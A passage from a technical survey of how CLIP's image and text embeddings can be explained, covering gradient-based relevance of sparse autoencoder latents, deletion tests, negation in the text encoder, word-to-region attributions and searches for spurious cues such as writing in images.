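| Activation times Logit Lens | 2.4 | 0.6 |

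Activation times gradient gives latent A a negative contribution, even though removing A does more than twice as much damage as removing B. The other scores all rank A first.

When A's activation is 3, the embedding leans too far towards A's direction, so weakening A improves the match. The score rises from 0.949 to 0.984 at an activation of 2 and reaches 1 at 4/3, where the embedding points exactly along the text. It then drops to 0.894 at 0.5 and 0.6 at zero. The gradient at 3 describes only the start of this change, and extrapolating it to zero gives a score of 1.044, which is impossible for a cosine. Its negative sign is still correct for a small change, since weakening A by a tenth would raise the score slightly.

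Integrated gradients do better here because they average the gradient along the whole path. In the table, only one latent changes at a time, so this average approaches the true effect of removing that latent as the number of steps grows. If both latents shrank together, the embedding would get shorter without changing direction, and integrated gradients would give the same wrong ranking. In a real embedding, shrinking the latents also changes the direction, because the bias and the error stay fixed.

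The two gradient scores in the example cancel, and in general the relevance scores of all the terms add up to zero. This is because multiplying every term of an embedding by the same factor changes its length but not its direction, which leaves the cosine unchanged. The sum is still zero with the LayerNorm, which also discards the length of its input. For the same reason, the scores sum to zero for a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's embeddings.

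A relevance of 0.02 when the score is 0.25 therefore does not mean that the latent contributes 8% of the score. If the latents' relevance scores add up to 0.06, those of the bias and the error add up to −0.06. A positive relevance means that strengthening the latent would turn the embedding towards the text.

The straight-line estimate is inaccurate for A because A makes up most of the embedding. If a latent is at right angles to all the other terms and its length is a small fraction r of the embedding's, the gradient estimate is about yr²/2 below the true removal effect. Activation times Logit Lens, divided by ‖x‖ to put it on the same scale, is above the true effect by about the same amount. For the latent with a tenth of the embedding's length and a score y of 0.25, each error is only about 0.001. Real latents overlap, but this suggests the two estimates should rank latents similarly when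 no single latent dominates.

### Where the straight line fails in larger networks

Most of the evidence on attribution patching comes from language models, where far more computation follows the component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used it to find the connections responsible for a behaviour. It worked well for this, but the paper reports only a weak correlation between the estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27).

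Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error to the curvature of everything downstream of the component. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the component therefore miss most of the error. They added the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The size of this term relative to the first-order estimate serves as a warning score. A value near 1 means that the estimate may be wrong in size or even in sign.

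For latent A, this warning score is 0.45, which is too low, since the true error is more than four times the estimate. Adding the second-order term makes the prediction worse because removing A changes the embedding too much for a parabola to approximate well. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path into several steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in a language model with 8 billion parameters.

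The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, an older language model. Exactly measuring a few components suspected of large errors could therefore remove much of the total error.

Two further studies show that the estimate's reliability depends on the size of the change and on the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared relevance with the effects of changing single latents. When the change was about as large as the latent's highest observed activation, the estimate had the right sign for nearly all latent-task pairs. At five times that size, it was off by more than half the true effect for most pairs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that turn images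 and instructions into robot actions. In one of them, π0.5, estimated and measured effects had no significant correlation (r = 0.089).

These results apply most directly to components in CLIP's earlier layers, which have attention and MLP blocks after them. *AtP* (2024) describes one source of error in the gradient there, a saturated attention softmax. When the softmax is saturated, small changes in its input hardly alter the attention weights, so the gradient is almost zero and an important component looks irrelevant. Only a LayerNorm, a projection and a cosine similarity come after the latents of the final class token, so such errors can arise in fewer places.

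### Deletion and insertion tests

Faithfulness is how well attribution scores match what happens when components are removed or restored. Dreyer and colleagues tested it on ViT-L/14 with 50 images from each of the first 100 ImageNet classes, using the class name as the text. In the deletion test, they ranked each image's latents by one of the scores, set the top ten to zero one by one, and recorded the cosine at each step. A good ranking makes the cosine fall quickly, so the area under the curve (AUC) is small. The insertion test starts with all latents at zero and restores them in order of relevance, so a good ranking gives a large AUC.

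Activation times gradient gave the fastest fall in deletion and the fastest recovery in insertion. In deletion, removing active latents in random order gave an AUC between 25.3 and 25.7, and plain Logit Lens gave 20.0. Integrated gradients and activation times Logit Lens both scored between 16.6 and 17.7, depending on whether the ranking came from the image itself or from an average over its class. Most of the gain over random order therefore comes from using both the latent's match with the text and its strength, and the correction term adds little. The standard errors are about 0.01, so image sampling does not explain even small gaps, but they do not cover variation across differently trained SAEs.

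Results from the other CLIP models support the same reading. Activation times Logit Lens was comparable to activation times gradient and integrated gradients in deletion, but often did worse in insertion. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that when only a few latents are present, the match with the text and the interactions between latents matter more than strength. Each new latent is then a large part of the embedding, and the correction term is also largest. Integrated gradients generally did better than the other scores when many latents were removed, but with ten steps they required about ten times as much computation as a single gradient.

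Activation alone was a poor guide to how much a latent contributes. In ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, it behaved oddly at the first step, which suggests that some highly active latents do not contribute to the score or even lower it. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a model that answers questions about pictures. Removing the 256 latents with the largest estimated influence on the output changed 38.3% of the answers, while removing the 256 most active ones changed only 8.3%.

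The CLIP comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, the exact effect of removing each latent. An image has at most 64 active latents in this SAE, so measuring every effect takes at most 64 runs through the LayerNorm, the projection and the cosine. That is less than a thousandth of the computation needed to encode the image. There is therefore little reason to use an approximation for the final class token, especially when one latent is very strong. The gradient saves much more computation in earlier layers, where each removal requires rerunning the later layers.

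### Which images to average over

Relevance is computed for one image, so finding what CLIP generally relies on for a class such as "crane" requires averaging relevance over a set of reference images. Dreyer and colleagues tried this with the 50 images of the class itself and, separately, with 500 images drawn at random from all of ImageNet. With the random images, every score that depends on reference images did much worse in deletion, and plain Logit Lens gave the best results.

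An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a latent for long-necked birds has a relevance of 0.02 to "crane" whenever it is active. If it is active in 40 of 50 crane photographs and one of 500 random photographs, its average relevance is 0.016 over the crane photographs but only 0.00004 over the random ones. A latent for outdoor scenes with a relevance of 0.001 in half of the random photographs averages 0.0005 over them, so it ranks far above the bird latent. With 1,000 equally common classes, 500 random images contain an average of only 0.5 images of each class. Logit Lens avoids this problem because it uses no images.

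The right reference set therefore depends on the question. Images of the class show what usually supports the score, and comparing a prediction against them shows whether it relies unusually heavily on some latent. They do not reveal cues that appear only in images of other things, such as construction machines that score highly for "crane".

Averaging can also obscure the direction of an effect. If a latent raises the score in half the images and lowers it in the other half, its average effect can be zero. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several attribution methods for SAE latents with direct interventions on a text task. Scores for single examples predicted the direction of an effect better than chance or averaged scores could explain, and averaging removed that advantage. How closely the attribution methods agreed with each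 other did not predict how closely they agreed with the measured effects. The deletion test is therefore still needed in CLIP, even though integrated gradients and activation times gradient give similar results there.

### Other approaches for CLIP

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, also try to avoid gradient estimates when explaining CLIP. They use CLIP's patch embeddings to group an image's patches into clusters, then mask each cluster and measure how much the prediction changes. For matching images with captions on MSCOCO, they report a deletion AUC more than twice as good as that of earlier methods. Part of this advantage may arise because the method and the test both remove parts of the image and measure the result. Like a heatmap, the clusters do not show which property of a region matters.

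Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, make the score itself a sum over named concepts. They learn a matrix A that maps both embeddings into a space with one entry per concept, such as "has feathers". The score for class k is then

Σⱼ (xA)ⱼ · (tₖA)ⱼ

with x and tₖ scaled to length one. Each product is one concept's contribution, and no error term or approximation remains. Training starts A at the text embeddings of the concepts. One part of the loss keeps it close to them, and another makes the new scores rank the classes as CLIP does.

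Ozdemir and colleagues call these explanations faithful by construction. They are faithful to the new score, which only imitates CLIP's. On most of their five test datasets, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of CLIP's, but on the full ImageNet it fell from 53.0% to 48.1% (harmonic means of accuracy on classes used and not used in training). When they gave more weight to imitating CLIP, accuracy improved, but concepts unrelated to the image began to appear in the explanations. An exact explanation of the new score can therefore miss a cue that affects only CLIP's score. A deletion test based on the new score would not reveal the missed cue, because removing the largest terms of a sum always lowers the sum.

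Gradient heatmaps for CLIP are also disputed. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) argues that Grad-ECLIP, which uses gradients of intermediate features, is equivalent to a simpler attention-based method, and rejects both.

### What a deletion test can establish

A deletion test checks attribution scores against an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a plausible list of concepts. If removing the top-ranked latents lowers the model's output score much more than removing random active ones, the ranking contains information about how the model computes that score. For ViT-L/14, activation size alone does not explain the result, because removing latents in order of activation lowers the cosine less than using rankings that also take the text into account.

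However, the test used only the text of the correct class. A latent for "photograph of an object" might raise the score of every class name equally, so removing it would lower the recorded cosine without changing which class scores highest. Finding out what decided between two classes would require ranking latents by their relevance to the difference between the two scores and checking whether removing them changes which score is higher.

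Deletion and insertion also test only the order of the latents, so doubling every relevance score would not change the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that such tests may disadvantage methods that spread relevance over many inputs, because a little noise can reorder inputs with nearly equal scores. The paper uses this argument to defend its own method, which had weaker insertion results on language models, but the reasoning also applies to an image whose score depends on dozens of weak latents.

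A harder problem is that the altered embeddings may not resemble those of any real image. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is often an arbitrary replacement value in language models. Setting activations to zero can also push a model far from its usual activations. Zero is less arbitrary for an SAE latent, since nearly all latents are at zero for any given image, but some combinations of zeros can still be unnatural. An image of a dog normally activates latents for fur, ears and snouts together, so deleting only some of them may leave an embedding that no photograph would produce. The insertion test starts even further from real embeddings, with no latents active.

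*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a geometric reason to expect this. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two of them are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from the centre. The paper proves that, in settings like this one, swapping single coordinates between enough pairs of activations must produce points outside the circle.

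When a deletion produces an unnatural embedding, the measured score is still the model's actual output for that embedding, but we may learn little from it about how the model treats real images without the concept. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that an intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway the model does not normally use, although researchers disagree about how common this is. This risk is smaller for the final class token, because only a fixed and fairly simple calculation follows it. In earlier layers, an unusual activation could trigger heads and neurons that would stay inactive for any real image.

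Finally, deleting a direction does not test whether its label is correct. If a latent labelled "snow" responds to all bright backgrounds, removing it gives the same curve as it would under the correct label. Changing the picture itself, as Klotz and colleagues did, also tests the label.

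## Splitting the text embedding and matching words to image regions

The relevance scores and deletion tests described so far take the text embedding as given, so they can be accurate and still miss the cause of an error when the text encoder misrepresents the prompt. Suppose the encoder gives "a photo with no dog" almost the same embedding as "a photo with a dog". A picture of a dog then scores high for both prompts, and a heatmap for "a photo with no dog" correctly shows that the dog's patches raised the score. The image encoder detected the dog, and the error comes from the text embedding, which barely reflects the word "no".

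Wording can also affect the score for reasons unrelated to the picture. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports higher scores for more frequent words and for captions of average length. A class with a common name may therefore outscore one with a rare name even if the image supports both equally. An ambiguous name such as "crane" causes other problems. *MM-SHAP* (2022) estimates how much a model relies on text and how much it relies on images. It found that CLIP relies almost equally on both in VALSE, a benchmark of true and false captions that differ in one linguistic detail.

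### The parts of the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer with a residual stream. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and the text embedding comes from an end-of-text token that follows the prompt. The steps that split the image embedding into contributions cᵢ can therefore split the text embedding into contributions dⱼ, and the numerator of the score becomes a double sum:

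x · t = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ · dⱼ

Each term is the joint contribution of one part of the image encoder and one part of the text encoder. Researchers have studied the text encoder's components much less than the image encoder's. Gandelsman and colleagues, and later Bu and Gandelsman, split only the image embedding and used text embeddings to label the pieces.

*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) examines in detail how the text side of CLIP handles the single word "no". It uses VALSE captions that differ only in whether they contain that word, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP scored the true caption higher in 68.6% of cases, where chance is 50%. To keep the captions the same length, the researchers added "some" to plural captions without "no".

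Their method, causal tracing, runs the encoder on the caption with "no" and stores every token's vector at every layer. It then runs the encoder on the other caption and replaces one vector at a time with the stored one. If the caption without "no" is the true one, the effect of layer l and position p is

[S(true) − S(true, vector at l and p replaced)] / [S(true) − S(false)]

where S is the score with the image. A value of 1 means that replacing this one vector changes the score as much as putting "no" into the sentence.

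Up to layer 3, the effect appears almost only at the position of "no". At layer 4 it drops sharply there and shifts to the last two positions, the full stop and the end-of-text token. These share the effect in layers 4 to 7, where no single position restores more than 60% of it, and from layer 8 on it is at the end-of-text token. The informative result is the transfer in the middle layers, because the method ensures that the effect starts at the one word that differs between the captions and ends at the final token, which supplies the embedding.

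The attention patterns fit this account. Quantmeyer and colleagues measured how much more each head attends to "no" than to the word in the same position in the other caption. Only 8% of heads showed a difference above 0.1, most of them in early layers. The largest difference was in a layer 4 head, where the full stop attends to "no". This head also scored high on 554 sentence pairs from another collection.

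This describes how information about "no" moves through the encoder but does not explain CLIP's mistakes. The heads attended to "no" as much in the cases CLIP got wrong, and the causal tracing results come only from the 153 of 490 cases it got clearly right. Some of the errors probably come from the image, since accuracy rose to 85% on pictures in which the object filled at least a tenth of the area.

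Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, looked for attention heads that encode negation in a CLIP model for chest X-rays. They switched off each of the text encoder's 96 heads in turn, both before and after fine-tuning the model on pairs of opposite findings. After fine-tuning, the heads that supported the image-text score clustered in the middle and late layers. The evidence is weak because it rests on one image and one prompt, "No evidence of pleural effusion." Without a comparison to a prompt that affirms the finding, the test can't distinguish a head that encodes "no" from one that encodes "pleural effusion".

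An error can also arise when both embeddings contain the right information. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often scores the correct caption no higher than one that swaps the colours. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces this failure to the comparison between image and text. Splitting each embedding separately would not reveal the failure, so attribution also needs to show which part of the text matches which part of the image.

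### Dictionaries shared by images and texts

One way to connect the two sides is to describe both kinds of embedding with the same set of directions. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, began with the entries of CLIP's own embeddings. For each entry d, they averaged the image's share of the activation over about 10,000 matching pairs:

R(d) = average of |x_d| / (|x_d| + |t_d|)

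Entries more than one standard deviation above the mean count as image-dominant, those more than one standard deviation below it as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal. For example, one image-dominant entry responds to repeated patterns, and one text-dominant entry responds to captions about couples hugging and cuddling.

Deleting these groups from a ViT-H/14 had small effects in the expected direction. Deleting the 426 image-dominant entries lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after deleting 426 random entries. Deleting the 554 text-dominant entries lowered a text classifier's accuracy from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random ones. The size of the cross-modal group is unclear, because Yan and colleagues call it the majority but list only 44 such entries out of 1,024 in their deletion test.

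They then trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the embeddings from both encoders. The top inputs for a given latent were more similar to one another than those for a given entry of CLIP's own embeddings, but untrained SAEs can also do well on such similarity measures. Yan and colleagues also observed that methods that make features more coherent tend to make them more specific to either images or texts.

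Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found a much more extreme form of this separation in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute. They trained SAEs on embeddings of COCO images and captions from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. In all four models, nearly all the heavily used latents were active almost exclusively for images or almost exclusively for texts. By contrast, most entries in Qin and colleagues' sparse CLIP model respond to both, probably because its contrastive loss, unlike an SAE's loss, rewards an image and its matching text for activating the same entries.

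A latent that is active only for texts can still have a direction that does little to distinguish texts from images. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each latent's direction to classify embeddings as images or texts. Many directions did barely better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They attribute the one-sided activations to the rule that keeps only the largest values. Suppose a "dog" direction gives 0.90 for captions about dogs and 0.80 for pictures of dogs (invented numbers). With a cut-off at 0.85, the latent is active only for texts, even though its direction fits both.

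Latents for different modalities can therefore still connect an image to a text. The researchers measure the connection between latents i and j with a bridge score:

B(i,j) = average of [aᵢ(image) · aⱼ(text)] × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Here a is a latent's activation, v is its direction, and the average is over matching image-text pairs. The score is high if one latent is active for the image, the other is active for its caption, and their directions are similar. The formula follows the double sum for the text encoder. If x is approximately Σ aᵢvᵢ and t is approximately Σ aⱼvⱼ, then each product aᵢaⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) is one term of x · t, and the bridge score is the average of that term. For example, if an image latent has activation 0.5, a text latent has activation 0.4, and their directions have a cosine of 0.6, the term is 0.12.

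For a single image and prompt, the unaveraged product shows which pair of concepts raised the score, apart from the reconstruction error. The averaged version, however, includes no mismatched pairs for comparison, so two latents active for almost every input can get a high bridge score without linking any particular content.

The dictionaries are only partly reproducible. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings from different random starting points, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.16. For the 512 most used of the 4,096 latents, which account for about 99% of total activation, the average was 0.92. Changing the mixture of images and texts in the training data also left the most used latents largely unchanged. A rare cue is more likely to depend on a little-used latent, so an explanation based on such a latent may not hold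 after the SAE is retrained.

### From two encoders to one score per word and patch

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) derives a score for each pair of word and patch. These scores can show whether the word "racket" in a caption matches the racket in the picture or the tennis court around it. Dictionary latents can't show this because they describe whole images and whole captions. An ordinary heatmap can't either, because it measures how each patch affects the score for the caption as a whole.

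Let f(I, T) = g(I) · h(T) be the score for image I and text T, where g and h are the two encoders. If their outputs have length one, f is the cosine similarity. The derivation needs two inputs that carry no information, a black image I₀ and a text T₀ made only of padding tokens. It starts from this difference:

f(I, T) − f(I₀, T) − f(I, T₀) + f(I₀, T₀)

The two subtractions remove the score that the caption gets with a black image and the score that the image gets with an empty text. The last term restores the part that both subtractions removed. Because f is a dot product, the whole expression factorises:

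[g(I) − g(I₀)] · [h(T) − h(T₀)]

Integrated gradients can split each bracket. For entry k of the image embedding,

gₖ(I) − gₖ(I₀) = Σᵢ (Iᵢ − I₀ᵢ) · G(k,i)

where G(k,i) is the average of the derivative ∂gₖ/∂Iᵢ along the straight line from I₀ to I. The matrix G is called an integrated Jacobian, a Jacobian being the table of all derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. The text encoder has a corresponding matrix H. Multiplying the two brackets and summing over k gives the attribution for image feature i and text feature j:

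A(i,j) = (Iᵢ − I₀ᵢ) · [Σₖ G(k,i) H(k,j)] · (Tⱼ − T₀ⱼ)

Moeller and colleagues derive this result by writing the four-term difference as a double integral of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂Iᵢ∂Tⱼ. The integral separates into G and H because neither encoder receives the other's input, so the derivation does not cover models that mix image and text before the final comparison.

Each patch and each token is a vector, so the last step sums A(i,j) over all entries of one patch and one token. This gives one number per pair, which is positive if the pair raises the score and negative if it lowers it. Adding these numbers over the tokens of a word or phrase gives its heatmap. Moeller and colleagues start from the vectors in each encoder's second-to-last layer and approximate the averages with 50 steps. By that layer, the vector at one position contains information from other positions, as with the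 patch heatmaps from the head decomposition.

With enough steps, the scores add up exactly to the four-term difference. They add up to the prediction only if the three reference terms, which use a black image or an empty text, are close to zero or cancel out. In an invented example, the prediction is 0.28, the caption scores 0.15 with the black image, the image scores 0.17 with the padding text, and the black image and padding text score 0.16 with each other. The attributions then add up to 0.28 − 0.15 − 0.17 + 0.16 = 0.12. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) cites earlier work on text-only encoders in which ignoring the reference terms made little difference. One can check whether this holds for a particular CLIP model by computing the three terms.

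### How well words match their regions

Moeller and colleagues tested the method on captioned images in which people had drawn boxes around objects. They used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k and 500 from HNC. For each object named in the caption, they recorded the share of positive attribution inside its box and whether the highest-scoring patch was inside it. The table gives the median share for ViT-B/16 models and how often the highest-scoring patch was inside the box. The fine-tuned versions received further contrastive training on the same dataset's training images and captions, without any boxes.

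| Training data | COCO, median share | COCO, top patch | Flickr30k, median share | Flickr30k, top patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3% | 79.0% | 64.4% | 72.1% |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned | 78.0% | 82.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| LAION | 49.4% | 63.3% | 38.2% | 52.0% |
| LAION, fine-tuned | 71.1% | 83.2% | 54.6% | 61.8% |
| DataComp | 38.5% | 56.0% | 32.8% | 48.9% |
| DataComp, fine-tuned | 72.4% | 75.1% | 50.7% | 56.0% |

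Elsewhere in the paper, some Flickr30k values for the fine-tuned models differ by up to four points from these. On HNC, the original OpenAI model had a median share of 57.0% and the LAION model 40.0%. All of these figures depend on object size, because a large box would contain much of the attribution even if it were scattered at random.

The method clearly did better than the alternatives. Interaction-CAM, which is equivalent to the same formula with a single integration step and zeros as references, had a median share of only 38.6% for the OpenAI model on COCO. In a deletion test on that model, removing patches in order of score gave an area under the curve of 16.3, compared with 20.5 for random order. None of the four other methods got below 20.2. In tests that deleted words instead, InteractionLIME did about as well, and slightly better on a fine-tuned LAION model.

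A model can classify images more accurately than another yet be worse at grounding, which means matching words to the regions they describe. Shankar and colleagues list an ImageNet accuracy of 73.5% for a ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp and 68.6% for OpenAI's, but the DataComp model in the table has much lower grounding scores. Grounding also varies widely between objects. In the LAION model, an average of 92% of the attribution fell inside the box for sheep, but 7% did for snowboards. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP models need direct exposure to some kinds of object before they can reliably connect word and region.

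But part of the variation may come from the attribution method. Shankar and colleagues excluded a ViT-B/16 trained on another dataset, DFN, because it gave negative attributions to the objects studied. They suspect a fault specific to that model or to their processing. A low grounding score could therefore mean either that the model doesn't connect the word with the object or that the method doesn't detect the connection.

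Negative scores can be informative in models where the method works. For COCO images with two different objects, the attribution between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the attribution between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. The caption "a dog beside a bicycle" can therefore score high overall even though pairing "dog" with the bicycle's patches lowers the score.

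Moeller and colleagues also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one. The new caption is an ordinary sentence, so this test avoids the unnatural inputs of a deletion test. The score and the attribution to the object's box each fell in about 95% of 100 hand-made COCO examples. On HNC, the score fell in 89.1% of pairs and the attribution in 74.1%, so in some pairs the drop in score probably came from other parts of the image.

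To find systematic weaknesses, the researchers sorted COCO cases with less than 20% of the attribution inside the box, about 200 for each of three models. They distinguish five categories:

- Correlated contexts, such as sports courts, bathrooms and offices, where certain objects usually appear together.
- Attribution that spills over the edge of the box.
- Objects that are covered or only partly visible.
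- Objects that the model mistakes for something else.
- Unusual or difficult scenes.

Correlated contexts account for about half of the cases in all three models. Moeller and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may not train the models enough to distinguish objects that often appear together, such as ducks and water. In these cases the attribution map does not match the box, though the model may still have given the whole caption a high score. The mismatches still show where a spurious cue could cause an error, for example in a picture of a racket in a shop.

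### Predicting where people look

A word can also gain support from an object it does not name. Shankar and colleagues used this to model a 1999 psychology experiment in which people looked at a scene while listening to a sentence. When they heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before anyone mentioned it, whereas "The boy will move" led them to look at several movable objects.

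The researchers applied the word-to-patch attributions to the experiment's 18 images and pairs of sentences. They set negative values to zero, scaled the rest to sum to one, and compared the attribution on the target object with the average on the other objects. Before the noun, the target's advantage was 0.227 to 0.318 larger with verbs like "eat" than with verbs like "move" in each of four CLIP models. In a pooled analysis, the difference was 0.267 before the noun (p < 0.001) and 0.033 at the noun itself, which was no longer significant. This decline was significant in the pooled analysis, but in only one of the four models when they were analyzed separately.

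A baseline that used only the text encoder showed a weaker, non-significant trend in the same direction. The effect may simply reflect an association between "eat" and "cake" in the training data. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish such an association from a prediction based on the whole sentence, in either the model or the human data.

Another reason for caution is that later words may affect the attributions of earlier ones. The researchers encoded each complete sentence once, then added up the attributions of the words up to a given point. They argue that this is legitimate because each token's vector in CLIP's text encoder depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for "eat" therefore contains no information about "cake", but the attribution for "eat" also depends on derivatives that pass through the end-of-text token, whose vector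 depends on the whole sentence. Computing the attributions for the unfinished sentence "The boy will eat the" would show how much this matters.

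## Unexpected cues found in text-prompted predictions

A word-to-patch attribution can show that a model's support for "racket" comes from a tennis court, but someone first has to pick that picture and that word. ImageNet's training set has over a million images and 1,000 class names, and each image activates up to 64 latents in Dreyer and colleagues' sparse autoencoder. Because no one can look at every combination, they propose two rules for selecting the latents a person should inspect.

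### Two search rules

The alignment rule selects latents that contribute a lot to a score but match none of the labels a user expects. For latent j, it requires

Rⱼ ≥ τ₁ and sⱼ ≤ τ₂

where Rⱼ is the latent's relevance to the prediction, sⱼ is its semantic alignment with the expected labels, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. With activation in place of relevance, this is the search that turned up the watermarks and car logos in ViT-L/14. The rule selects such latents whether or not they ever cause a mistake.

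The outlier rule compares a latent's relevance in one image with its usual relevance for the class:

z = (Rⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's relevance to the class name across photographs of that class. The rule flags a latent when the value is above 3.0. It does not use the latent's label, so it can flag latents that the alignment rule misses. For example, a latent for construction machines may closely match the label "crane", but photographs of the bird rarely activate it.

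The threshold of 3.0 sounds stricter than it is. In a normal distribution, only about one value in 740 lies that far above the mean. Dreyer and colleagues note that the rule assumes roughly normal relevance scores, or enough samples for the central limit theorem to apply. But that theorem concerns averages, while the rule tests single images, and most latents are at zero for most images. Suppose a latent contributes the same amount whenever it is active, and it is active in a share p of the class's photographs. Its z-score in any image that activates it is then

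z = √((1 − p)/p)

which exceeds 3 whenever p is below 0.1. To a first approximation, the rule flags any latent that is active in fewer than a tenth of the class's own photographs, even if its contribution is no larger than usual.

This works well for "crane", but it also makes the rule miss cues that are common in the class. If a water latent supports "duck" in 80% of duck photographs, its z-score in a picture of an empty lake is only 0.5. The picture could score as high for "duck" as a photograph of a real duck without being flagged.

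### From a high-scoring picture to a category

Dreyer and colleagues applied the outlier rule to ViT-B/16, using every fifth image in ImageNet's training set. "Crane" is one of their examples, but the numbers in this walk-through are invented.

1. Take the photographs of the class, about 200 in the real search, and compute each one's score with the class name and the relevance of every latent. Suppose the bird photographs have an average score of 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.02. One latent has an average relevance of 0.0002 with a standard deviation of 0.001.
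2. Among the images of all other classes, keep those that score above the class average minus 1.5 standard deviations, which is 0.23 here. A photograph of a building site scores 0.25, so it stays in.
3. Compute the latents' relevance in these images. The latent has a relevance of 0.012 for the building site, so its z-score is 11.8. The search also requires at least ten non-zero activations, which removes latents that hardly ever respond.
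4. Look at the high-scoring images that activate the flagged latent strongly. They all show construction machines, so the reviewer files the case under words with several meanings.

The calculation only establishes that a number is unusual. The explanation comes entirely from the last step, in which someone decides what the images have in common. Photographs of construction machines, for example, may also share a bright sky or yellow paint.

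The search compares each image's score with the scores of true class members, but it does not check whether the image scores higher for another class name. A picture can therefore enter the catalogue as a false match for "Egyptian cat" even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly. This makes the catalogue a better guide to errors in an image search for one phrase than to classification errors.

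### The four kinds of case

Dreyer and colleagues sorted the cases into four kinds:

- 76 involve words with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 involve compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". A picture can match one word of such a name without showing what the whole name refers to.
- 21 involve writing in the picture.
- 57 involve spurious correlations.

Two-thirds of the 232 cases therefore come from the wording of the class name. Each case is a flagged latent paired with a class name, so a case with ten images counts as much as one with a thousand. A class list with fewer compound names than ImageNet's would give a different mix.

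It is unclear how many of the 57 spurious correlations are new. The tests after the search also use 50 known ImageNet artifacts, which Neuhaus and colleagues published in 2023. If the 57 included these artifacts, the search would have found only 182 of the 232 total cases, but Dreyer and colleagues write that their procedure revealed over 220. These totals suggest that all 57 are new. However, the paper's example pictures show artifacts from the 2023 work, with ID numbers above the SAE's 30,000 latents, alongside the other spurious correlations, and Dreyer and colleagues never state directly that all 57 are new.

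The flags are automatic, but people reviewed them and assigned the categories. Dreyer and colleagues don't report what share of the flags turned out to be harmless or meaningless. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers kept most of the flags, which would make the rule a good detector, or threw out thousands, which would mean it mainly shortened a manual search. There is also no list of all the cues the model relies on, so no one can calculate how many the search missed.

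### Errors caused by writing in the picture

Researchers had documented errors caused by writing in images by 2021. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP models with a ResNet image encoder. Some of these neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, Spider-Man in costume and the written word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". When a picture of a thing and a picture of its name activate the same neuron, that neuron's output does not distinguish between them.

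OpenAI caused an error using one such neuron, number 1330, which responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog activated the neuron, and the model classified the dog as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a meerkat with the word "iPod" printed over it eight times. The model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder reported that a handwritten note reading "iPod" had the same effect, leading CLIP to recognise an apple as an iPod.

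In these demonstrations, someone added the text on purpose. The 21 cases in the later catalogue come from ImageNet's training photographs, so writing can produce false matches in an ordinary image collection too. The search used only some of ImageNet's photographs. It also looked only at 1,000 class names, so a user who searches for brand names may get false matches more often.

### What better prompts change

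Dreyer and colleagues use an area under the curve, which they call the spurious AUC, to measure how well CLIP separates true images of a class from the false matches. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true image scores higher than a randomly chosen false match. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

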